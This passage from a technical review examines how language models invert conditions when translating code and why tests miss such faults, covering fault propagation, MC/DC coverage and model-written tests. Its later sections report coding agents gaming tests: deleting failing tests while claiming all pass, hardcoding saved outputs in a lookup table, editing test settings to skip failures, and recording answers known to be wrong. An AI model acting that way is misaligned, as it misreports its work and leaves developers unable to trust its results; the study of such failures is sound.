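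These figures are a poor guide to how often a translator goes wrong, because the collection contained only places where a person had already made a mistake, and Codex had to guess a statement that a translator can read in the original. They do show that a model can assign a wrong statement as high a probability as the right one. *LLMs are Bug Replicators* (2025) reports a similar result for seven models, the newest of which was GPT-4o. On code prone to bugs, they averaged 151 correct completions and 149 buggy ones, and 44% of the bugs were identical to past bugs.

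*LLMs Lean on Priors, Not Programming Language Semantics* (Thimmaiah, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how models handle familiar symbols with unfamiliar meanings. The models were given short programs in a small version of C, together with formal rules for running them, and had to work out the final values of the variables. One version of the rules swapped the meanings of `<` and `>`, `==` and `!=`, "and" and "or", and pairs of arithmetic operators such as plus and minus. Another version replaced the usual symbols with ones from a rare ancient script. The table gives the percentage of programs the models got right, with a range where the result depended on which of two notations the rules were in.

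| Model | Usual meanings | Rare symbols | Swapped meanings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 99–100 | 94–100 | 97–98 |
| GPT-5-mini | 99–100 | 94–99 | 79 |
| o3-mini | 100 | 84–95 | 41–63 |
| QwQ 32B | 98 | 82–86 | 7–71 |
| GPT-4o-mini, told to work step by step | 65–78 | 27–38 | 2–3 |

All the models except Gemini did worse with familiar symbols whose meanings had been swapped than with symbols they had rarely seen. Their main difficulty was therefore setting aside what `<` normally means, rather than following new rules. A model faces a similar task when it has to pass a mask to a function where `True` has the opposite meaning. But the experiment probably exaggerates the risk, because real libraries' conventions appear in training data, while a version of C in which plus means minus does not. The swaps also affected arithmetic, so the scores do not measure errors in conditions alone.

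Studies of negation in ordinary language suggest a related weakness. *How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) compared models' answers to pairs of prompts that differed only in a negation. The eight models, which included GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, changed their answer in only 29% to 63% of cases. *How Language Models Process Negation* (2026) found that most models were nearly perfect on positive statements and much worse on negated ones. Internal measurements showed that the models did respond to the negation, but the response often failed to reach the output. Both studies tested ordinary sentences, so it is unclear how far their results apply to code.

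The closest match to the access rule comes from *Chain-of-Code Collapse* (2025), which reversed the goals of programming problems. Gemini 2.5 Flash sometimes implemented only part of the reversed logic, as a translator does when it negates everything except the comparison. On other problems it ignored the reversal and reverted to the well-known solution. The scores for the hardest reversals, between 0% and 17%, are unusable because many tests still expected the original behaviour and failed correct answers.

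Models are much better at working out whether a given condition is true. *Demystifying Errors in LLM Reasoning Traces* (Abdollahi, Tasnia and colleagues, 2025) tested how well four reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer, could predict the output of 427 Python programs. On valid inputs, the models made about 17,000 predictions and got some 1,400 wrong. Only 89 of these were control-flow errors, such as misjudging an `if` or a loop condition, while about 670 were calculation errors. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Flash took two different characters to be equal. So a model that inverts a condition may well understand the original and go wrong when it writes the new one.

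### How often translations contain an inverted condition

No study reports how often translations contain inverted conditions. The published categories are either too broad or do not include them. Yin and colleagues attribute 8% to 12% of failed translations to logic errors, a category that combines wrong boundaries in loops and conditions with logic that the model added or left out. *TransLibEval* (2025), a study of translations that depend on outside libraries, attributes about 80% of failures to library-related errors, such as calls to an irrelevant function. Tambon, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2024), in *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code*, sorted 333 bugs into ten patterns, none of which is an inverted condition. Those bugs came from code that models wrote from descriptions, not from translations.

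*IRONPROOF* (Blain, 2026), a paper about a tool that translates COBOL into Python and checks the result, comes closest to giving a rate for inverted conditions. Blain declares a financial interest in the tool. As a comparison with the tool, Claude Opus 4.7 translated 586 mostly short COBOL programs in April 2026, with an instruction to preserve conditions exactly. A solver, software that searches for inputs on which two programs differ, found such inputs for 38 of the translations. Ten of these had errors in conditional logic, where the model had mishandled combinations of "and" and "or", nested branches or `NOT`. Blain does not report how many of the ten were inversions.

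All ten errors were among the 146 programs that Blain had not generated automatically from simple patterns, a rate of about 7%. The model translated the 440 generated programs correctly, which brings the rate across all 586 down to 1.7%. The solver was also inconclusive on 28 translations, which may contain more errors.

Neither percentage is a reliable estimate for other code. The 586 programs included only those the tool could already handle, which excludes most programs that read files or contain loops. The solver compared the Python with the tool's interpretation of the COBOL, which is not always right. In August, Blain checked 49 programs that the tool had marked as equivalent against a real COBOL system. At least one value differed in 24 of them, mostly because the tool ignored how COBOL truncates numbers to fit their fields. Some of the 38 errors may therefore come from the tool rather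 than the model.

### Reasoning models and agents

A reasoning model can write out the De Morgan steps before it writes any code, and indirect evidence suggests that this helps. In the experiment with swapped operators, the best scores all came from reasoning models. Telling the four older, non-reasoning models to work step by step raised their scores from 24–33% to 65–78% when the operators had their usual meanings, but they still scored only 2–8% when the meanings were swapped. Long programs remained difficult even for the best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored 69% with the usual meanings and 26–39% with swapped ones on machine-generated programs of around 800 lines.

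*Not What You Meant* (2026) also found a wide gap between models. Logic-programming languages define "not" in several ways, and the study told models which definition to use. Llama3-8B and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 80% on programs where all the definitions give the same answer, and far lower where the answers differ. The study also reordered the rules of each program, which does not affect the correct answer. The three open models changed their answers in 54–67% of cases, and the leading commercial models in 0–15%.

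Agents have a further advantage because they can run the translation and correct it. Liang, Ingram and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Framework for Deep Learning workload migration via In-Context Learning*, measured how much this helps when moving neural-network code from PyTorch to JAX. They used eleven modules, including attention layers, and counted a translation as correct if its numerical outputs matched the original's almost exactly. A model with a simple prompt got one module right. With detailed instructions and a loop in which it fixed its own errors, it got three right, although eight of the eleven ran. When the researchers added worked examples and tests based on the original's real outputs, it got ten right. They added both at once, so the result does not show how much each contributed.

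Reasoning models and agents have probably made inverted conditions less common, but nobody has measured this directly. Even an agent that compares the translated code's outputs with the original's will miss an inverted attention mask if none of its test inputs includes a mask.

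## What a test needs in order to catch an inverted condition

A single test should catch an inverted condition if it evaluates the condition and checks the effect. The condition has the wrong value almost every time the program evaluates it, which should make this one of the easiest faults to find. A test can still miss it, because the test may run the line that contains the condition without evaluating the condition, and a wrong value inside the program does not always make the test fail.

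### Four steps from a fault to a failed test

A test has to complete four steps to detect a fault:

1. The test's input makes the program run the faulty code.
2. The faulty code produces a wrong value.
3. The wrong value affects the program's output.
4. The test oracle reports that the output is wrong.

A test that completes the first three steps triggers the fault. It detects the fault only if it completes the fourth as well.

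The first three steps come from research in the 1980s. Thompson, Richardson and Clarke (1993), in *An Information Flow Model of Fault Detection*, credit Morell with the idea that a fault creates an error which then has to spread to the output, and Offutt with the separate requirement that the test must reach the faulty statement. *Improving the Software Development Process Using Testability Research*, by Voas and Miller, treats the three steps as necessary and sufficient for a program to fail. Li and Offutt added a step for the oracle in *Test Oracle Strategies for Model-Based Testing* (2017). This step is needed because most of a program's final state can be wrong while the oracle checks only the parts that are right (*Coincidental Correctness in the Defects4J Benchmark*, 2018).

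Thompson and colleagues show how a wrong value can disappear before it reaches the output. Their small example program has a plus sign where it should have a multiplication sign. All five of their test inputs produce a wrong value there, but only two produce wrong output. On one of the other inputs, the program multiplies the wrong value by zero. On another, it uses the wrong value in a comparison that still gives the right result. On the last, it takes the wrong branch, but that branch happens to compute the same numbers as the right one. A test can miss an inverted condition in this last way too, if both branches compute the same result for the test's input.

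### The access rule, case by case

The access rule discussed earlier lets in administrators and anyone with a share link that has not expired. In the faulty translation, the translator negated everything except the comparison:

```python
def refuse(admin, has_link, expires_at, now):
    return not admin and (not has_link or expires_at >= now)   # should be <
```

The rule depends on three yes-or-no facts, which gives eight combinations.

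| Administrator | Has link | Link date expired | Original | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes | yes | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | yes | no | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | yes | allowed | allowed |
| yes | no | no | allowed | allowed |
| no | yes | yes | **refused** | **allowed** |
| no | yes | no | **allowed** | **refused** |
| no | no | yes | refused | refused |
| no | no | no | refused | refused |

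The two versions differ only for non-administrators who have a link, because Python reaches the comparison only for them. Under short-circuit evaluation, Python skips the right-hand side of `and` when the left is false, and the right-hand side of `or` when the left is true. For an administrator, `not admin` is false, so Python skips the rest of the condition. For a non-administrator without a link, `not has_link` is true, so Python skips the comparison.

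The comparison alone determines the function's result whenever it runs, so any test that reaches it makes the function return the wrong result. The surrounding application could still hide the mistake, for example if it lets everyone read public documents and the test uses one. The test could also pass if its oracle checks only that the server replied and accepts a refusal page as a reply.

Some code always evaluates both sides, as the operators `&` and `|` do on pandas columns. There the comparison would run for all eight combinations and give the wrong value each time, but the rule as a whole would still give the right result in six of them.

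### Full coverage without running the comparison

Consider a test suite with two tests, one for an administrator and one for a stranger without a link:

```python
assert refuse(admin=True,  has_link=False, expires_at=200, now=100) == False
assert refuse(admin=False, has_link=False, expires_at=200, now=100) == True
```

Both assertions are correct, and the faulty translation passes both. The tests run the function's only line, and an `if refuse(...)` in the calling code would take both branches. A coverage tool that counts lines and branches of the source would therefore report 100%, even though the tests never run the comparison. They would pass even if `expires_at` were misspelled in that line, because Python looks up a variable only when it evaluates it.

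A NASA tutorial on testing aviation software, Hayhurst (2001), describes the same gap with the rule `A or B`. Two tests, one with only A true and one with both false, produce both outcomes but cannot distinguish `A or B` from `A` alone. The tutorial also cites an estimate that tests that run every source statement of a logic-heavy program may run 75% or less of its compiled instructions.

The gap exists only where a rule combines several conditions. If an `if` has a single condition, taking both branches means evaluating it as both true and false, so a test suite with full branch coverage and a sound oracle will catch an inversion. Hayhurst reports that about 81% of the 20,256 logical expressions in five aircraft systems from 1995 had a single condition, but a few had 36 or more.

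### Modified condition/decision coverage

Modified condition/decision coverage (MC/DC) is a stricter measure designed for rules with several conditions. *Applicability of modified condition/decision coverage to software testing* (Chilenski and Miller, 1994) is one of its founding papers. A "decision" is the whole rule, and a "condition" is a part of it that contains no `and`, `or` or `not`. To satisfy MC/DC, a test suite must show that each condition can change the decision's outcome by itself, usually with two tests in which only that condition and the outcome differ.

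In the access rule, the expiry date changes the outcome only for someone who has a link and is not an administrator. MC/DC therefore requires both of the combinations on which the faulty translation goes wrong. Four tests are enough for the whole rule:

| Test | Expected | Faulty translation |
|---|---|---|
| Administrator, no link, date not expired | allowed | allowed |
| Other user, no link, date not expired | refused | refused |
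| Other user, link, date not expired | allowed | refused |
| Other user, link, date expired | refused | allowed |

Each test differs from the one above it in a single condition, and the expected outcome changes each time.

A decision with n independent conditions generally needs at least n + 1 tests for MC/DC, compared with 2ⁿ to try every combination. For 36 conditions, that means at least 37 tests instead of about 69 billion. Running all 69 billion would take almost 22 years at 100 tests a second.

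MC/DC determines which inputs to test, but not what the results should be. Hayhurst warns that people who derive tests from the code tend to treat its output as the expected result. A tester who did that here would record the faulty answers in the last two rows as correct, and all four tests would pass. Models that write tests can make the same mistake. Under the aviation standard, testers avoid it by deriving tests from the requirements, and a translation team can take the expected results from the original program.

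Dupuy and Leveson (2000), in *An Empirical Evaluation of the MCDC Coverage Criterion*, applied MC/DC to about 6,000 lines of C that controlled the orientation of a NASA satellite. They tested the software against its specification and then added the tests that MC/DC required. They found one problem only because MC/DC required them to check the second condition in an expression, but that problem turned out to be harmless.

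Another fault they found closely resembles an inverted condition. The program used different figures depending on whether the satellite's solar paddles were open, because that affects how the satellite turns. It checked whether a variable equalled 1, but the programmers had since changed the variable to hold 15 when all four paddles were open. The check was therefore false when it should have been true, and the program used the figures for closed paddles. The earlier simulations ran this code, but the two sets of figures were so similar that nobody noticed the difference in the output. The coverage analysis exposed the fault because the tests could not make the condition true. Ordinary branch coverage would have found it too.

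Measuring coverage and designing the extra tests took about 40% of the total testing time. But MC/DC was not much harder to achieve than branch coverage, because only 11% of the program's decisions combined several conditions. The study covers a single program, so these figures may not be typical.

### The chance that random tests find the fault

Random testing may find the faulty access rule without anyone analyzing its structure. A test that uses one of the eight combinations, chosen at random, has a 6/8, or 3/4, chance of missing the fault. Five independent tests all miss it with probability (3/4)⁵, or about 24%. Reducing that probability below 1% takes 17 tests.

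These odds depend on how the tester chooses the inputs. Suppose only one test request in fifty comes from a user who has a link and is not an administrator. The probability that a hundred random requests all miss the fault is then 0.98¹⁰⁰, or about 13%. Tests copied from a typical day's traffic may be less likely to catch the fault than tests drawn evenly from the eight combinations.

A boundary mistake is much harder to find this way. Suppose the translator correctly reverses the comparison but writes `expires_at <= now` instead of `expires_at < now`. The two differ only if the request arrives in the exact second at which the link expires. Assume that every test user has a link and is not an administrator, so the comparison always runs. If the link expires during a given day and each test picks a whole second of that day at random, the chance of hitting the right one is 1 in 86,400. The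 chance that 1,000 tests find the fault is:

```text
1 − (1 − 1/86,400)^1,000 ≈ 1.15%
```

It would take about 60,000 tests to have an even chance of catching this fault, but only one if the tester deliberately sets the two times equal. The four MC/DC tests above would probably miss it, since none of them has to use equal times.

Tests miss the two faults at different steps. They do not reach the inverted comparison, whereas they reach the boundary mistake every time but almost never get a wrong value from it. In *PIE*, Voas (1992) proposed estimating the probability of each step separately. In the method Voas and Miller describe, a tool runs the program on random inputs and counts how often each piece of code runs. It then makes small changes to that code to see how often they alter the program's data, and overwrites values in the data to see how often the output changes. A team can use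 the estimates to find where tests could miss a fault, even if the program has passed all its tests so far.

### Conditions that real test suites fail to check

Tests in working software projects often leave conditions unchecked. In *Probe to Generate*, Li, Xu and colleagues (2026) studied SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 bug-fixing tasks from open-source Python projects. They altered the developers' correct fix for each task and ran the project's tests on the altered versions. For 385 tasks, at least one wrong version passed every test.

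That 77% exaggerates the everyday risk. Most of the wrong versions came from GPT-5-mini, which had seen the tests and had instructions to write something likely to pass them. Simple mechanical edits, such as swapping one operator for another, produced passing versions in only 50 tasks. There were 209 such versions, and 109 of them involved a change to a condition or a true-or-false value:

| Edit | Wrong versions that passed |
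|---|---|
| Condition always false | 55 |
| Condition always true | 16 |
| `==` and `!=` swapped | 13 |
| True-or-false value changed | 9 |
| Boundary moved, such as `>` to `>=` | 7 |
| Whole condition negated | 5 |
| `and` and `or` swapped | 4 |

Eighteen of these are complete inversions, made up of 13 swaps of `==` and `!=` and 5 negations. The paper does not report how many edits of each kind it tried, so these counts can't be converted to survival rates. Still, it makes sense that the table has more conditions fixed at false than inverted ones. A condition fixed at false gives the right answer whenever the answer should be false, so a test can evaluate it and still pass. An inverted condition always gives the wrong answer, so it can pass only if the tests never evaluate it or if the wrong answer does not affect the results they check.

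The researchers also examined why the tests had missed the wrong versions in 77 tasks. In 43, the tests tried too few kinds of input. In 15, they skipped one of the paths that the fix had changed, and in 13 their assertions were too weak. In one weak test, the code was supposed to return a series of page objects, but the test converted the result to a plain list and checked only the contents, so code that returned the wrong type of object passed. The remaining 6 depended on something in the environment that the tests had not set up.

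Tests also miss mistakes that coding agents weren't asked to make. *SWE-ABS* (Yu, Cao and colleagues, 2026) strengthened the tests for the same collection and ran them on 11,041 agent-written fixes that had passed the original tests. The stronger tests rejected 2,184, or about 20%. In one task, the code had to convert a password to text before passing it on, but the original test used only passwords that were already text, so 25 fixes without the conversion passed.

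Both studies are about bug fixes, and the tests for a bug fix mainly check that one particular bug is gone. A translation has to preserve everything the program does, so tests like these would be an even weaker check on it.

### Triggering and detecting faults in model-written code

Hamidi, Konstantinou and colleagues measured triggering and detection separately in *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (September 2026). Five models, including GPT-5-mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, wrote 233,300 Python programs from task descriptions. About half of the descriptions were deliberately defective, for example ambiguous or incomplete. The researchers compared each program's output with that of a reference solution and found 73,785 faulty programs.

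They then removed 43,272 programs whose faults were easy to trigger, leaving programs in which fewer than about a quarter of the tests triggered the fault. From these they kept only the hardest fault for each pair of task and model, 6,066 in all. The faulty access rule would have been a borderline case, since exactly a quarter of the eight combinations trigger it. They would have removed an inverted condition that every test reached, because it would have counted as an easy fault.

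A model also wrote a large pool of tests. The researchers built small test suites by adding random tests from this pool until each suite matched the whole pool's statement coverage, branch coverage or mutation score. They did this 100 times for each fault and each measure.

| Measure used to choose tests | Faults triggered (%) | Weighted by number of faults (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Statement coverage | 32.9 | 37 |
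| Branch coverage | 38.9 | 44 |
| Mutation score | 32.2 | 40 |

The middle column gives the study's averages, which count every combination of model and benchmark equally, even though one benchmark supplied 3,925 faults and another only 91. The last column corrects for this, using the study's detailed results. Branch coverage ranks first in both columns, although according to the paper's abstract, mutation testing does marginally better than the coverage measures. The order also varies between benchmarks, so the study gives little reason to prefer one measure over the others.

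The tests detected only about 1–2% of the faults. They often caused the programs to produce the wrong output but did not report it as wrong. The model had written the tests for the faulty programs, and earlier research has found that models shown faulty code tend to write assertions that match what the code does.

The researchers tried to fix this by having a model write new assertions for the fault-triggering inputs from the task description alone, without showing it the code. For suites chosen by mutation score, detection rose by about 6.6 percentage points on average, and the best result for any model and benchmark was 28.6%. Detection did not change for suites chosen by statement or branch coverage. The researchers attribute this to the new assertions leaving the test inputs unchanged. That would explain why coverage stayed the same, but better assertions on the same inputs should still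 detect more faults.

These figures don't measure the share of translation faults that tests catch, because the study deliberately selected the hardest faults and its programs came from written prompts, many of them defective, rather than from existing code. A translation team can also compare the translated program's output with the original's, which detects every triggered fault as long as the comparison covers the part of the output that is wrong. The triggering rates of 32–39% are therefore a more useful guide for translation than the detection rates, but only for faults as hard to trigger as these.

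## When the model also translates or writes the tests

A test can detect a fault only if its expected value is right. In many migrations, the model that translates the program also translates its tests or writes new ones, so one misreading can put the same mistake in both. The tests then pass despite the mistake.

### How one mistake gets into both the code and the test

In the access rule, the original function `allow` returns true for a user with a valid link. Suppose the original program has a test for this:

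```python
assert allow(admin=False, has_link=True, expires_at=200, now=100) == True
```

The new function, `refuse`, should return the opposite, so a correct translation of the test ends in `== False`. The faulty translation, with its inverted comparison, returns true for this user. A wrong test that accepts this result can arise in two ways. A model can run the new code and record the result as the expected value. Or it can copy the assertion and change only the function's name, much as it copied the comparison. Both give the same line:

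```python
assert refuse(admin=False, has_link=True, expires_at=200, now=100) == True
```

If a model copies the tests' expected values unchanged, they are now all the wrong way round, so tests fail where the translated code is correct and pass where it is wrong. The table shows the rule's four MC/DC tests with their expected values copied this way.

| User | Copied expected value | Correct value for `refuse` | Faulty `refuse` returns | Test |
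|---|---|---|---|---|
| Administrator, no link | true | false | false | fails |
| Other user, no link | false | true | true | fails |
| Other user, valid link | true | false | true | passes |
| Other user, expired link | false | true | false | passes |

An agent that repairs failing tests one at a time would correct the first two expected values and leave the last two unchanged. The suite would then pass, because the only two tests that could have caught the fault would still expect the wrong values. An agent that worked out why the first two tests had failed would flip all four expected values, and the last two tests would then fail and expose the inverted comparison.

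The usual measures of test quality don't reveal the problem. These four tests evaluate every part of the rule, so coverage is complete. A mutation-testing tool might repair the program by changing the faulty `>=` to `<`. The two wrong tests would then fail, and the tool would count the repair as a planted fault that the tests had caught. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate* (2026) found that coverage was at least a moderate guide to bug detection when models wrote tests from correct code, but not when they wrote them from buggy code.

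### Where the expected value comes from

The best source of expected values is usually the original program. Running it, as *BabelCoder* does, gives the right answer even if the model has misread the code. *ACT* (2025) describes another translation system that derives tests from the original source. It uses only the declarations of the translated functions, not their bodies, which keeps translation mistakes out of the prompt. But a model that works out expected values by reading the original, without running it, can still misread the same line both when translating it and when writing the test.

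A specification, a written description of what the program should do, is also independent of the new code, but one with enough detail is hard to find. In *TestSuiteBench* (Egashira, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues, 2026), agents wrote tests for command-line programs from long, carefully refined specifications. When the agents used the developers' own documentation instead for 30 of the programs, the share of planted faults that GPT-5.6 Sol's tests caught fell from 25.5% to 4.0%.

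A model's tests catch the fewest faults when it writes them from the new code. In *On the risk of coding before testing*, Konstantinou, Tambon and Papadakis (2026) collected faulty programs that five models had written for short Python tasks, leaving out those with the most obvious faults. Tests that a model wrote in the same conversation as the faulty program detected about 14% of the faults, compared with 25% when the model saw only the task description. Asking the model to reason step by step or to check its own tests did not close the gap. Once a model had seen the code, adding the description made almost no difference.

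The tests written from the description alone did not cover noticeably more lines, and they often triggered fewer faults. Their advantage therefore probably came from better assertions, although the researchers did not check the assertions directly.

*Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (Zhao, Zhou and Cohen, 2026) gives an example of a bad assertion. A Java method was supposed to treat two pieces of text as equal if they contained the same characters, even if they were held in different types of object. The buggy version returned false when the types differed, and a model that had read the buggy code wrote a test requiring false.

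In one study, 11 models, mostly from 2025, wrote tests for 318 Java methods with real bugs. When the models worked from the buggy code, 3.84% of their tests passed on the buggy version and failed on the fixed one, compared with 0.46% when they worked from the fixed code. Working from the buggy code also lowered the share of tests that found the bug from 8.51% to 2.98%. These percentages are small because most tests never trigger the bug. On average, a model wrote at least one test that passed only on the buggy version for about 62 of the 318 methods.

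The tests improved somewhat when the model first described the buggy method's purpose and then wrote tests from that description alone. The share of tests that asserted the buggy behavior fell to 2.69%, and the share that exposed the bug rose to 4.50%. Leaving the code in the prompt next to the description removed most of the benefit. A translation team can do better by basing the description on the original program.

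Tests with correct expected values can still miss faults if their inputs are badly chosen. In the main experiment by Egashira and colleagues, which covered 165 programs, 96% of the tests from the best agent, which used Claude Opus 5, passed on the correct program, but together its tests caught only 55.5% of the planted faults. The faults were deliberately narrow, and for most of them, a single reference test caught the fault. For example, one command should have accepted several files, but the faulty version ignored the second. GPT-5.6 Sol's test missed this because it supplied only one file.

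When Sol could run the correct program as well as read the specification, the share of valid tests rose from 94.4% to 98.4%, but the share of faults caught rose only from 37.7% to 38.1%. A team with a working original is in much the same position. It can run the original to get the right answer for any input, but it still needs a way to choose inputs that expose the faults.

### Agents writing tests from scratch

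*Can Coding Agents Write and Transpile Unit Tests?* (Pasternak, Langley and colleagues, 2026) provides the broadest evidence on coding agents. The researchers work for Code Metal, a code-translation company that could benefit from evidence that general-purpose agents translate tests badly. In their first experiment, however, those agents did well.

Researchers took 240 open-source projects of up to 10,000 lines, a third each in Python, C++ and Rust, and removed the human-written tests. Three agents then wrote new ones. The researchers planted up to 120 faults in each project and measured the share that each test suite caught.

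| Who wrote the tests | Mutation score, all projects | Mutation score, projects over 5,000 lines | Line coverage, all projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code, Claude Opus 5 | 0.818 | 0.752 | 0.926 |
| Cursor, Grok 4.6 | 0.776 | 0.647 | 0.913 |
| Codex, GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.724 | 0.546 | 0.873 |
| People | 0.625 | 0.566 | 0.762 |

On average, all three agents beat the human suites, but their lead shrank on larger projects, where Codex fell slightly behind. Part of the advantage came from writing more tests. Each human test covered 8.5 lines of the program on average, compared with 2.2 for Claude Code and 3.7 for Cursor, though Codex's tests averaged 11.6.

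These scores measure how well a suite detects changes to the existing code, not whether that code was correct. The agents also had instructions to leave the code unchanged and finish with a passing suite. To see how the agents chose expected values, the researchers examined 675 records of Codex writing tests, three for each of 225 projects. In 75 (11.1%), the final suite contained an oracle failure, meaning that Codex had accepted wrong or accidental behaviour as correct or had weakened an assertion until it no longer checked what it should.

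In one of these cases, a geometry library calculated the area of a circle as 2πr² instead of πr². Codex identified the error in its written reasoning, but its final test still required an area of 8π for a circle of radius 2, where the right answer is 4π. In another case, Codex first wrote a test that checked for a specific error when inputs were missing. The program instead failed later with an unrelated error about subtracting missing values, and Codex changed the test to check for that error.

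The 11.1% is a rate per test-writing run, from one model in one agent, and does not directly apply to translated tests. It shows that a recent model can recognise a bug and still write a test that would fail if the bug were fixed. The researchers also tried a prompt that told Codex, among other things, not to change an expected value just to match the program's output. On 41 projects, the mutation score rose from about 70% to 74%, but they did not report whether oracle failures became rarer.

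### Agents translating existing tests

For their second experiment, Pasternak and colleagues used 50 of the C++ projects. Each agent received the C++ program, its human-written tests and a finished Rust translation of the program, and had to translate the tests into Rust.

| Test suite | Mutation score | Edge-case coverage | Line coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human-written C++ tests | 0.559 | 0.340 | 0.747 |
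| Translated by Claude Opus 5 | 0.514 | 0.297 | 0.651 |
| Translated by Grok 4.6 | 0.513 | 0.289 | 0.638 |
| Translated by GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.489 | 0.287 | 0.612 |

Another model lists unusual inputs, and edge-case coverage is the share of them that the suite tries. Losses are modest on average but vary widely between projects. In 55% of projects the translated tests caught fewer planted faults than the originals, and in the worst case all three agents lost nearly 70% of the original score. The agents had similar results on most projects, which suggests that the difficulty comes mainly from the task and not from a particular model.

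Some of the loss may come from the comparison itself. The C++ tests run on the C++ program and the translated tests run on the Rust program, so the two sets of planted faults cannot be identical.

The researchers also had agents write tests from the Rust code alone, without the C++ program or its tests. These suites nearly always matched or beat the translated ones on mutation score. A migration team would still be wrong to replace its old tests with generated ones, because a suite written from the Rust code can score well while treating every translation fault in that code as correct behaviour.

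The instructions for translating tests create a similar blind spot. They allowed an agent to skip a test that it could not translate because the Rust program behaved differently from the C++, and told it to stop once the whole suite passed. In a real migration, such a test is the most valuable in the suite because it exposes a difference between the two programs, so an agent should report it instead of skipping it.

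*ReCodeAgent* (Ibrahimzada, Kroening and colleagues, 2026) reports more favourable results. Its system, running Claude Sonnet 4.5, translated 1,484 tests between three pairs of languages. All 1,891 expected values in the equality assertions matched the originals, and only 11 tests had a different number of assertions. But people who checked a sample by hand judged 88% of the tests accurate. A test can have the right expected value and still set up the program incorrectly or call the wrong function.

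The translated programs passed 98% of the tests that the system had translated itself and 93% of the human-validated versions, which the system had not seen. The gap is consistent with the system's own tests sharing some of its mistakes, but it isn't clean evidence of this because some of the validated tests were wrong. One gave a function a list where the Java original gave it two separate strings, so the correct translation failed the test.

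Even a perfect translation of a test keeps the original's weaknesses. One Go test checked only that a name parser did not crash on the input "I am a Popsicle". A Rust translation of the parser passed the test but got the full name wrong.

### Moving tests to a new test framework

Sometimes a model migrates only the tests, from one framework to another. Many Python projects, for example, have switched from the unittest testing framework to pytest. In *Testing Framework Migration with Large Language Models*, Alves, Montandon and Hora (2026) had GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4 repeat 40 such migrations that developers had already done, using various prompts and settings. Of the 480 attempts, 247 (51.5%) failed when the researchers ran them.

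That headline figure, published in February, depends heavily on one project. All 156 attempts on redis-py failed, mostly because the models mishandled the code that sets up each test. Without redis-py, the failure rate is 28%. Both models are also old now.

Failures like these are at least visible. A wrong expected value usually is too, because the program has not changed and contradicts it. The program can't expose an assertion that has become too weak, however. The 233 successful migrations all had the same coverage as before, which the researchers took as evidence that the tests' behaviour was intact. Coverage can't establish that, as these two lines show:

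```python
assert total([2, 3]) == 5
assert total([2, 3])          # accepts any non-zero number
```

They run the same code and give the same coverage, but the second would miss almost any mistake in the sum.

Developers change the meaning of assertions too. *TestMigrationsInPy* (Alves and Hora, 2025) contains 923 test migrations done by hand. In one of them, `self.assertEquals(func, oauth_callback)` became `assert func is oauth_callback`. The first checks that two things are equal, and the second checks that they are the same object. The two checks give the same result for ordinary functions, but two separate lists with the same contents would pass the first and fail the second.

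If a team changes the program and the test framework together, it has no unchanged program to check the new tests' expected values against. Python teams can avoid this by moving the program first, since pytest can run tests written for unittest. For web applications, tests that send requests from outside, like those in ScarfBench, do not need translating.

### Making the tests pass without fixing the code

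Most of the errors described so far are unintentional. The model misreads something, and the test repeats the misreading. An agent can also make the test suite pass after a test has exposed a fault, by changing the test or by writing code that works only for the tested inputs.

In *AI Deleted My Tests and Said 'All Tests Pass'*, Nam describes an extreme case. Nam was moving typia, a library that generates code for checking data, from TypeScript to Go. The agent had instructions to translate the files one by one, keep the algorithms, and continue until the tests passed. The tests had about 80,000 lines and were built around 168 sample data structures. Each attempt ran overnight.

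In the first attempt, the agent left out about two-thirds of the core logic and deleted the tests that failed. It reported that all tests passed, which was true of the remaining tests.

Nam then added a rule against modifying or deleting tests. This time the agent left the tests alone, but it didn't translate the logic either. It ran the original TypeScript program on all 168 structures, saved the output, and wrote Go code that looked up the saved answer by name. In outline:

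```go
switch typeName {
case "ObjectSimple":   return "...saved output..."
case "ArrayRecursive": return "...saved output..."
// 166 more
}
```

The tests passed until Nam added one new structure, which was not in the table.

For the third attempt, Nam banned lookup tables. The agent rebuilt the library on top of Zod, another data-checking library that cannot handle some cases typia was designed for. The agent then edited the project's automatic test settings to skip the categories that still failed.

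The fourth attempt succeeded. Nam had switched to GPT-5.5 and translated one 270-line file by hand as an example, and says it is impossible to tell which change was responsible. The post is one developer's account, written partly to entertain, and it doesn't name the models that failed. It is good evidence that such failures can happen, but it doesn't show how often.

The circle-area test falls between a slip and this kind of evasion. Codex noticed the error while reasoning, but its instructions ruled out fixing the code and required a passing test suite. It could have left the assertion out and reported the bug, but recording the wrong answer also satisfied the instructions.

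A slip and an evasion look the same in the test results, but an evasion is easier to spot in the code changes. Nam found deleted tests, edited settings and a table of 168 answers by reading the changes, where anyone could see them. A slip leaves a plausible function and a plausible test that agree with each other, with no failed test in the history to suggest an error.

The remedies differ too. The system in *Documentation-Guided Agentic Codebase Migration from C to Rust* (2026) lets its repair agent edit the translated code but not the tests, which prevents the agent from deleting or weakening them. But another agent has already translated those tests, and if that agent misread one, the repair agent may have to break correct code to make the test pass. Taking expected values from the original program prevents this problem, but it would not have stopped the lookup table, whose answers all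 came from the original. The table failed on a held-out input, which the agent had not seen while writing the code.

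## Faults that appear only in the running system

Even a test with well-chosen inputs and correct expected values can miss a fault if it runs the program under different conditions than users do. A unit test calls one function or class by itself, usually in a single, freshly started process (a running copy of the program) with an empty database and test settings. It can't detect a fault that depends on another part of the running system.

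### What a unit test leaves out

Some faults, such as the helper file left behind by the SQLite port, appear only after a particular series of events. To see this one, a tester has to put the database into the mode that uses helper files, have SQLite copy the pending changes into the main file, switch back to the older mode, and check which files remain, so a test that omits the final check will pass.

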